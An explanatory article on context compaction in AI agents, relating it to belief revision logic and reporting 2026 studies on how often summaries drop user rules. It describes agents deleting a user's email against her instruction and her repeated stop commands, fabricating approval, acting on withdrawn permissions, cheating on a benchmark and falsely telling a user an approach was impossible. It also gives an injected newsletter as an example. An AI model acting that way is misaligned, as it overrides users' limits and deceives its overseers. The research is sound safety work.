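# Which commitments must survive when an agent compresses its memory

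## How agents compress their history, and the logic needed to study it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, reading files or messages, running commands, and choosing each next step from the results. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task produces more than that. Agent software handles this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The older part often contains commitments, which are the beliefs, rules, permissions, and refusals (with their reasons) that should still shape what the agent does. Belief revision theory, a field between philosophy and computer science that took shape in the 1980s, studies how to give up some beliefs while keeping the rest, and it gives exact definitions of operations that compaction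 performs loosely.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was sorting her email. She ran it on a Mac mini at home and had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one. In posts that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post drew close to ten million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress the following week.

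The best evidence for what happened is a screenshot of the chat that Yue posted. It shows the agent issuing a series of commands, including a "nuclear option" to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asks what it is doing. By 6:03 she has told it to stop three times, but it keeps issuing commands. It is less clear how much mail the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages, Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete.

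Yue herself attributed the incident to compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. None of these accounts reproduces the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. Yue had deleted every such line she could find in the agent's instruction files before the incident, but Windows Central reports that she told a questioner she might have missed one.

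When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her order and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the order had survived. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue asked what had happened given that she had told it to wait. Once a user has mentioned a rule, a model can apologise for breaking it whether or not the rule was in its context window an hour earlier.

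Her explanation is at least credible, because the same thing happens under controlled conditions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an inbox, tools to list, read and delete mail, and nearly the same instruction. The agent deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before. In the session printed in full, the summary omitted the instruction and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email.

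Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning a user's requirement about how a task may be done. It stays in force until the user changes or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the goal, such as clearing an inbox, unchanged, so an agent that has lost the constraint can keep working with no outward sign that anything is missing.

### What the software does when the window fills

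A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between one reply and the next. The software around it sends the history again each time, and the model answers from that text. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and current windows hold from about 100,000 to a million of them. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, H is the history so far, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the size of the window and α a fraction that the developer picks. Compaction starts when

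ℓ(H) ≥ αL

and the software then replaces H with C(H), the output of the compactor C. From that point the model has C(H) and whatever arrives later, and nothing else unless the software or the agent fetches it.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, starts compacting at 90 per cent of the context window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, in the version current in late 2026, gives a threshold of 75 per cent, or less when the window is small and the software must reserve room for the summary. One of Anthropic's toolkits starts at 100,000 tokens regardless of the window's size. Developers have reasons to compact before the window is full, because long prompts cost more and, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* notes, the quality of responses falls as a conversation grows.

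Agents usually compress their history by prompting a model to summarize it. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which a file-analysis job of more than fifty exchanges, close to 100,000 tokens, is reduced to two or three thousand tokens. The summary has headings for the task, the state of the work, discoveries, next steps and "context to preserve", and the last of these contains a single line about how the user likes reports laid out. The default prompt asks the model to include any constraints the user specified and any promises made to the user, but the model can fail to do so. Anthropic lists tasks that need "precise recall of early conversation details" among the poorer uses of the feature.

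The length of a summary depends surprisingly little on the length of the history it summarises. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on histories of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, from 2,048 tokens to 98,304, the average summary grew about threefold, from 981 tokens to 3,015. The summary was therefore 48 per cent as long as the shortest histories and 3 per cent as long as the longest. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed its length. Over ten runs with identical input and prompt, the summaries varied in both length and content, and they varied more as the input got longer. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the exact numbers may not carry over to stronger ones.

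Sometimes the summariser never receives the sentence. OpenClaw now caps the input to its built-in summariser at 160,000 characters, about 40,000 tokens. With a million-token window, compaction starts at 750,000 tokens, so the summariser receives roughly a twentieth of the history. Half of this allowance goes to the newest messages. A quarter goes to the user's own older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters, because those carry "the asks, decisions and corrections". A tenth goes to the oldest messages, and the rest goes to samples spread across the remaining history. Reserving space for the user's messages might have helped Yue, but this version of the software dates from about nine months after her incident and may differ from the one she ran.

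Other methods do not use a summary. The crudest drops old turns. Inspect's version keeps only the system message, the opening input and, by default, the most recent 80 per cent of the conversation. The loss is easy to predict because it does not depend on a model's judgement. A rule that the user typed halfway through the conversation will eventually be dropped, while one in the opening input will stay.

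A gentler method clears the outputs of tools, such as file contents or search results, but keeps the surrounding conversation. Once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's version replaces each result except the three most recent with a placeholder. In a job like Yue's, most of the text is probably email that the agent fetched with a tool, so this method could free most of the space and still keep her instruction word for word. But the agent can lose beliefs this way. If it read something in an email and never wrote it down, clearing the result removes the only copy in the context window.

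An agent can also write notes to files before compaction begins. Inspect warns the model as the threshold approaches and prompts it to save key decisions, discoveries and next steps. OpenClaw can optionally run a silent turn for the same purpose, and compaction goes ahead if that turn fails. Notes stored in files don't have to fit in the context window, but a model still has to decide what to write down.

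Someone can read the output of any of these methods and look for a missing rule. But the compaction in OpenAI's API returns an encrypted item that the company says is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can check what survived only by watching what the agent does next.

### Text in the window and text on disk

Compaction rarely deletes anything. OpenClaw and Inspect both keep the full conversation on disk, and in Inspect compaction changes only the model's input. Yue's instruction was very likely still in a file on her Mac mini while the agent emptied her inbox, but that made no difference because the model's next action depends on the text in its context window.

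Saving instructions to disk helps when they are reloaded into the agent's context, and products differ in what they reload automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads a project's main instruction file after each compaction. Instruction files in subfolders enter the message history when the agent opens a file they apply to, and later compaction summarises them away with everything else. Compaction can therefore drop one saved rule and keep another from the same project, even if both were in force beforehand. According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw restores sections of the instruction file AGENTS.md after compaction only if the user turns this on.

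Yue had typed her rule into the chat, where it had no such protection. After the incident, the agent wrote it into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. This lets the model read the rule again but doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it. Anthropic says Claude treats its instruction files as context, not as "enforced configuration".

### Sentences, models and consequences

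To say exactly what a summary has lost, one needs a way of saying what the history contained. Logic supplies it, at the price of some simplification. Start with atoms, which are statements that are simply true or false. Three will do for Yue's case:

- d: the agent deletes mail
- c: the user has confirmed
- t: this is the test inbox

Logicians build longer sentences from these with the symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). Yue's instruction becomes d→c, "if the agent deletes mail, the user has confirmed". Logicians count an "if … then" sentence as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

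An assignment of true or false to every atom describes one way things could be. With d and c alone there are four, and an assignment that makes a sentence true is a model of that sentence. (The word has nothing to do with language models here.) The rule d→c has three models out of the four:

| d: the agent deletes | c: the user has confirmed | d→c | Model of the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
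| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | yes |
| false | false | true | yes |

The rule fails on one line of the truth table, deletion without confirmation, which is what happened on Yue's evening. Adding the variable t splits each line in two, giving eight assignments, six of which are models of the rule.

A sentence follows from a set of sentences when every model of the set is also a model of that sentence. The set {d→c, ¬c, ¬t} means that deletion requires confirmation, the user has not confirmed, and this is not the test inbox. Only one of the eight assignments satisfies all three sentences, the one that makes d, c and t all false. So ¬d follows, meaning that the agent does not delete, although ¬d is not in the set. If a summary omits the rule and keeps only {¬c, ¬t}, two assignments satisfy it, and d is true in one of them. So ¬d no longer follows, even though every sentence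 in the summary is accurate.

Logicians write Cn(A) for everything that follows from a set A. If A is part of B, then Cn(A) is part of Cn(B), so a compactor that only deletes sentences can lose consequences but never create new ones. A compactor that rewrites sentences can create new consequences, as in the summary where "suggest deletions" had become "delete".

A belief set is a set that contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Even with three atoms it has infinitely many members, since it includes every restatement of each one, so nobody could store it. A person or program instead writes down a belief base, a finite set such as {d→c, ¬c, ¬t}, from which the rest follows. No reasoner, human or artificial, draws every consequence of what it has written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with a reading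 that allows for this, in which a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. For example, an agent that has accepted "not until I confirm" and knows that no confirmation has come is committed to not deleting, even if it never draws that conclusion.

The formula d→c leaves out parts of Yue's instruction. The instruction covered archiving as well as deleting, and its "until" refers to time, which the formula doesn't represent. The formula also describes what the agent does, whereas Yue was giving an order. If the agent disobeys, the formula is false, though we would ordinarily say that the agent broke a rule. The simple version is still enough for studying which statements follow from which.

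### Changing what is believed

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of belief change in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It has three operations on a belief set K. Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K÷p, removes p and whatever else must go so that p no longer follows. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. An agent that reads a new message usually expands its beliefs, but it needs revision when the message contradicts something it believed. Contraction looks most like forgetting, and the theory includes conditions, or postulates, that a rational contraction should meet.

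Two belief bases that generate the same belief set can generate different belief sets after the same operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

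A summariser can turn an Abe into a Bob even if everything it writes follows from the history. Suppose the history contains {d→c, ¬c}, where d→c means that the agent deletes only if the user has confirmed. The summary reads "the user has not confirmed; the agent is not deleting anything", which is {¬c, ¬d}. The two bases have the same single model over d and c, so they generate the same belief set, and comparing their consequences would reveal no difference. Suppose the agent then finds an overlooked message in which the user did confirm, so it has to give up ¬c and accept c. The original base becomes {d→c, c}, which leaves the agent free to delete. The summary becomes {¬d, c}, so the agent still holds back, although its notes give no reason to.

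That error is harmless, but the same substitution can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the user has confirmed and the agent is deleting, so the base is {d→c, c, d}, and the summary keeps {c, d}. The consequences are again identical, because d→c follows from c. The agent then learns that the confirmation was meant for a different inbox. Revising the original base by ¬c means giving up either d or d→c, since the two together contradict ¬c, so the agent must either stop deleting or drop the rule. In the summary, nothing connects d to c, so the agent replaces c with ¬c, keeps d, and continues deleting without permission.

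### A length limit and a named target

Compaction resembles contraction, but the two operations start from different things. Contraction starts from a belief set and a sentence p already chosen for removal, and the theory describes how to remove p while losing as little else as possible. It sets no limit on the size of what remains. Removing one sentence from a history of ten thousand may leave 9,999, which is an excellent result by the theory's standards.

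Compaction takes a history and a size limit, such as a share of the context window or OpenClaw's default maximum of 16,000 characters for summaries. It doesn't require any sign that part of the history is false, doubtful or out of date. Yue had not withdrawn her instruction, and no new information counted against it, but it was in the older part of a conversation that had become too long.

A size limit alone does not determine which sentences to keep. If there is room for only two of the three sentences in the base {d→c, ¬c, ¬t}, the compactor could keep {¬c, ¬t}, {d→c, ¬t} or {d→c, ¬c}. These are correct contractions of the base by, respectively, the rule (d→c), the fact that the user has not confirmed (¬c), and the fact that this is not the test inbox (¬t). The theory applies once someone has specified which sentence to remove, but here nobody has, and it gives no way to choose one. The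 choice matters because only {d→c, ¬c} still implies ¬d.

In practice, a model often decides what to drop by judging what matters for finishing the task. Sometimes the choice depends on length. When the facts that OpenClaw's summary is supposed to keep do not fit, for example, the software drops the longest identifiers first. To apply contraction to an agent's memory, a designer has to supply a list of the sentences that may be removed, or at least an order in which to remove them.

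## How often compaction drops rules

In 2026 several research groups measured how often a summary leaves out a rule that still applies, and their results vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept 17 per cent of the rules they planted in long histories. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that it kept 81 per cent of the constraints in real coding sessions. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, instead counted forbidden actions, which rose from 0 to 30 per cent of episodes after a single compaction. The studies used different summarisers, kinds of rule and definitions of failure, which explains much of the variation.

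### Inside the inbox experiment

To imitate Yue's incident, Wang and colleagues filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and put an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in charge of it. The delete tool did not require approval, so the user's instruction was the only restraint on the agent. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The researchers produced 20 compacted histories this way and resumed each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions.

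The instruction survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37 per cent). These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 separate summaries, but the gap between them is wide.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. An agent can evidently break a rule that is in its context window, so missing rules and broken rules need to be measured separately.

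### Retention and compliance

Wang and colleagues score a rule's retention as 1 if someone reading only the compacted text could recover the rule, even in paraphrase, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.4 did the scoring and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases the human checked.

Compliance is whether the model then obeys the rule. For each rule, the researchers wrote a request with two possible replies, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. For example, if the rule is never to send messages on the user's behalf, the request is to email Sarah, and the model must choose between drafting the email and sending it. The compliance rate is the share of tests in which the model picks the reply that follows the rule.

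A model that has never seen the rule still picks that reply about half the time, so raw compliance flatters a bad compactor. Effective retention corrects for this:

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_max − c_none)

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_none is compliance when the agent has the full history without the rule, and c_max is compliance when the researchers add the rule after the compacted text, right before the request. A value of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means that compliance was the same as if the user had never stated the rule.

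With gpt-oss-120b as the compactor and OpenClaw's prompt, the three rates on one set of agent transcripts were 60.7, 46.1 and 98.4 per cent. Effective retention was therefore (60.7 − 46.1)/(98.4 − 46.1), or about 0.28. But compliance was only 65.1 per cent with the uncompacted history, which still had the rule in its first message, and that would score 0.36 on the same scale. The model often failed to act on a rule 100,000 tokens back even without compaction, and effective retention attributes that failure to the compactor as well.

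### Rules planted in long histories

Most of Wang and colleagues' work is a test suite called CONPACT. It uses three kinds of history: transcripts of agents using tools, long research tasks, and ordinary chats with ChatGPT. They wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric units" or "don't open the confidential folder", and placed each one in the first user message of 50 histories of each kind, which gave 750 tests per kind for each compactor. These histories were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary compactor, was instead tested 300 times per kind, on histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of rules each compactor kept.

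| Compactor | Agent transcripts | Research tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes single tokens) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
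| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The headline 17 per cent is the plain average of these 24 figures, and it describes none of the compactors well. The two GPT-5.4-mini rows average 50 per cent, and the other six average 6 per cent. Keeping only the last five turns could not preserve the rule, because it was always in the first turn.

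GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98 per cent of the rules in research tasks and under 7 per cent in chats. The chat histories are the most artificial of the three. At 100,000 tokens, each consists of about 128 separate conversations joined end to end, so the subject changes many times after a rule is given in the opening message. A summariser could understandably treat the rule as part of an old conversation, although the standard wording began "For the rest of this session".

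Compaction drops far fewer rules from shorter histories. In agent transcripts, retention was about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew. At 100,000 tokens, the average summary was 182 times shorter than its source.

A rule's position in the history also affects whether it survives. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, a rule in the first message of an agent transcript survived 36 per cent of the time, one in the middle 57 per cent, and one in the last message 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the request for a summary, which comes after the history and is therefore closest to the latest messages. Halving the length of the history raised retention by 23 points for rules at the start, 13 for those in the middle and 1 for those at the end, which fits that explanation. Users tend to give ground rules when they set a task, and on this evidence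 rules given then are the most likely to be lost.

Users can improve retention a little by changing how they state a rule. Prefacing it with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9 to 22 per cent for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt, and also adding "For the rest of this session" raised it only to 24 per cent. Repeating the rule helped for about the first ten repetitions and hardly at all after thirty. The compactors did worst on rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, and the language models generally did best on preferences between equally good answers, but no type of rule averaged above 36 per cent retention.

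Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint raised retention on the chat histories from 1 to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen3. Storing the rules outside the summary, which is one of the methods for making commitments unremovable, works far better.

The researchers also tested 126 rules that they had not planted, taken from GitHub issues (bug reports and requests posted by programmers). Coding agents had already worked under these rules. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of them, yet compliance after compaction was between 80 and 86 per cent. It was 80 per cent even with LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than one rule in a hundred. The agents' earlier work may have shown what the rules required, or the agents may have been likely to comply anyway. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no versions of these histories produced without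 the rules. A low retention rate is therefore a poor guide to how many rules an agent will break.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, tests the agent's behaviour. Each scenario starts with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does some harmless work before receiving a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. The request includes everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. A program, rather than a model, checks the resulting tool call for violations, such as an outside address, and counts them.

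Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. He repeated this under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. The main comparison is between the 189 episodes with the full history and the 189 after compaction. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, models broke a rule in 30 per cent of episodes, though the rate ranged from 59 per cent for DeepSeek and Kimi, through 41 for GPT-5.4-mini and 19 for Claude, to 4 for Gemini and 0 for GLM. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, so the rate after compaction was roughly two-thirds of the rate with no rule.

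He then sorted compacted episodes from five of the models by whether the rule had survived. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. This pool includes episodes with hostile text planted in the history, which can make the loss worse. Sorting cannot prove that the missing rule caused the violations, so he also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes when its summary omitted the rule, and in none after he put it back.

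In the main experiment, each model worked from its own summaries. Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, to find out whether the summariser or the agent was responsible for the violations. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation. Each cell is based on 15 episodes on the five tasks with company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
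|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in 53 per cent of episodes when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, so its earlier apparent immunity came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. That slightly overstates the result, because DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93 per cent of episodes with DeepSeek as the agent and 33 per cent with Claude. Averaged across the table, changing the summariser moves the rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moves it by up to 26. The surrounding software also matters. GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes when it ran with LangMem, a widely available memory library.

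The effect also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Five of the nine tasks involved company rules that no model could guess, such as a spending limit of 100 dollars or a ban on writing emails in any language but English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 33 to 67 percentage points, with an average of 50. The other four tasks involved safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number or not switching off audit logs, and violations of these rose by an average of 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse such requests, so the refusal doesn't depend on the summary. A test that used only safety norms would therefore find compaction nearly harmless.

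Chen also varied the summary's word limit and where the rule was stated. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88 to 23 per cent. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule as a standing instruction.

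### Constraints from real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues studied compactions in 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 read the part before a compaction and listed the constraints that the user had stated and that still applied, for a total of 269. It then judged whether someone reading only the next summary would still know each constraint.

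Summaries dropped 19 per cent of the constraints when Claude was the judge and 24.5 per cent when GPT-5.6 Sol was. Both judges found that the loss depended heavily on the type of constraint. By Claude's count, summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9 per cent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser writes down what the agent needs to continue, whereas process instructions and scope exclusions are needed only to continue correctly. A feature requirement also leaves traces in the code, where the agent can find it again, but an exclusion such as "Don't touch the login page" does not.

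A companion experiment used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The task forbids copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping or deriving from the original program. The first summary in a run dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Over all the compactions in a run, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73.

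In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ProgramBench, agents were about twice as likely to break a rule before the next summary if the latest one had omitted it, but the rates were 0.6 and 0.3 per cent, and chance could explain that difference too. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly cheated before any compaction.

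These weak results are consistent with the strong ones from ConstraintRot, which followed every compaction with a request designed to break the rule. Its 38 per cent is therefore the risk when the rule has been lost and the agent is then asked to break it. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. The danger from one compaction depends on how often the rule disappears, how often a situation arises where it matters, and how often the agent then does the wrong thing unprompted. The second factor was high in Yue's case, because a rule against deleting matters at every step of a job that consists of choosing mail to delete.

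### Why one study finds 17 per cent and another 81

The quality of the summariser probably explains most of the difference. Most of the compactors in CONPACT were open-weight models that run on a single graphics card, while the SWE-chat summaries came from a commercial product. Real people wrote the constraints in GitHub issues, as they did in SWE-chat, yet the weaker models kept at most 28.6 per cent of them. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, kept 88 and 98 per cent of planted rules in two of the three kinds of history.

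Artificial histories explain some of the rest. A planted rule about metric units is unrelated to the text around it, and nobody mentions it again. In real work an agent often restates a constraint, so keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 per cent of the GitHub constraints but almost none of the planted ones. Users also add constraints throughout a session, and late ones survive better.

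The studies also count somewhat different things. Over a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, most of which wouldn't qualify as side constraints because they are part of the goal. Excluding them lowers the share of constraints kept in the summaries from 81 per cent to about 74, so the difference in definition explains only a small part of the gap.

A designer could not learn much about another system from either average. In both studies, instructions about how to work did badly, and this pattern carries over better because it held despite the differences in models and methods.

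### Rules that fade while still in the window

Agents can stop following a rule as their history grows, even without compaction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a scripted debugging job, with eight formatting rules introduced in the second turn. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. The rules stayed in the context window throughout. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time.

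Gamage infers that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. One proposed reason is that only obeying a requirement leaves a visible example in each reply for the model to imitate. The data support a narrower claim. The study ran 4,416 trials, but results for individual rules exist for only four models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed nearly everything at every depth. In the other three, the ban on bullet points accounts for most of the failures, while the models almost always obeyed the ban on the word "however". Qwen 3.5 also broke a requirement, to end each reply with a fixed tag, in more than half of trials at every depth. Whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade like the ban on bullet points remains untested.

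Searching the context can reveal that compaction deleted a rule, but not that a rule has faded, because a faded rule is still there word for word. Only the agent's behaviour reveals fading. Fading cannot explain Chen's result from editing summaries for GLM-5.1, because that model never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. That history is short, though, and both effects occur in longer ones.

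For some models, a rule fading in a long transcript is a worse problem than compaction dropping it. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B full agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens with a rule at the top. The model chose the reply that followed the rule 45.7 per cent of the time, against 44.5 per cent with no rule. Compaction raised the figure to 59.8 per cent, even though only about a fifth of the summaries kept the rule. A rule that survives is in a summary of a few hundred tokens, where a weak model can use it.

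### Later models, and rules that nobody gave

Most of the models in these studies had successors by the end of 2026, and the later measurements do not repeat the same tests. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that agents had solved in three out of three attempts. After compaction, the average success rate was 56.7 per cent, and the best model's was 68.5 per cent. These figures measure whether agents finished the tasks, not whether they kept to rules. They also somewhat overstate the harm from compaction, since agents would fail a few of these tasks on a fourth attempt even without it.

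Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied whether an agent keeps to a decision, rather than a rule, after compaction. In one coding session, Qwen3.8-27B had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After compaction it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers replayed the session from just before that point. The agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary. With their own method, which keeps the visible words of user and agent verbatim, it did so in 24 of 35. The newer GPT-6.1 Terra abandoned the decision in all 20 runs with ordinary summaries. These results come from a single case, picked because compaction had gone wrong in it. They also report that in earlier work their method had less of an advantage in keeping facts and commitments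 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that stronger models write more complete summaries.

Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with a record of what each task permitted. Between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent imposed a restriction that did not exist, and between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent claimed a permission that did not. Such errors are far rarer than omissions, but a false permission can do direct harm. In one task, someone approved a change and then withdrew the approval. The summary recorded only the approval, and the agent went ahead with the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced sentences of this kind with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and in a later set from 17 to 11 in 48.

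## Deciding which beliefs, rules and refusals must survive

Since a length limit does not determine which parts of a history to drop, a designer needs some other standard. For an agent, the natural one is what it may do later. An item has to survive if its loss could make a forbidden action look permissible, or a permissible one look forbidden. Anyone applying this standard can ask four questions about each item:

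1. Is it still in force?
2. Could it affect anything the agent might still do?
3. Could the agent read it again, or work it out again, from a source that will still exist?
4. Who issued it?

The table applies these questions to an invented inbox job of ten lines.

| | Line of the history | What decides the matter | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: suggest what to archive or delete | In force; defines the task | Keep, including the word "suggest" |
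| 2 | User: don't delete anything until I confirm | In force; affects every deletion; exists only in the chat | Keep word for word |
| 3 | The mail tool lists 460 messages | The agent can run the tool again | Drop |
| 4 | An email gives 30 June as the end of the lease | Affects which mail matters; the agent can reread the email | Keep a pointer to the email |
| 5 | A newsletter tells "AI assistants" to delete older mail | Never in force; the sender has no authority | Drop |
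| 6 | User: leave the Travel folder alone until I've checked in for my flight | Lapsed at line 9 | Drop |
| 7 | User asks the agent to forward the payroll file to Marco; it refuses because he isn't on the approved list | The request may return | Keep the refusal and its reason |
| 8 | User: mail from Lena is about a court case, even if it looks like spam | Affects what to delete; no other copy | Keep |
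| 9 | User: I've checked in | Its only effect was to end line 6 | Drop |
| 10 | Agent proposes deleting 212 promotional emails; no answer yet | A later "yes" would refer to this list | Keep, with the list |

Lines 6 and 9 have to stay together. If the summary kept only line 6, the agent would avoid the Travel folder for ever. Keeping a permission without its later withdrawal is the opposite mistake, and it is more dangerous, as one of Chu's tasks showed.

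The third question works differently for facts and for rules. An agent that needs the date of the lease and doesn't have it will probably notice and search for it, but nothing prompts the agent to look for a prohibition it has lost. The agent can therefore reasonably drop a fact it can look up, but it can safely drop a rule only if the software reloads that rule automatically. In line 4, the only copy of the fact is in a mailbox that the agent is clearing out, so the pointer becomes useless if the agent later deletes the email.

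The answer to the fourth question determines whether line 5 is a rule and who can lift a genuine rule. If the summary reads "no deletions until confirmation" without mentioning the user, the agent might accept an email containing the word "confirmed" as confirmation. This is one reason to label stored items with their source.

### The future-behaviour test

The four questions are rules of thumb, but the requirement behind them has an exact form. Let P(h) be the set of actions the agent may take next after a history h, and let hz be that history followed by further events z. A compactor C meets the requirement if

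C(h₁) = C(h₂) only when P(h₁z) = P(h₂z) for every continuation z.

Two histories may share a summary only if, after every possible continuation, including the empty one, the same actions are permissible for both histories. This is because the agent sees the same text in both cases and cannot treat them differently except by chance.

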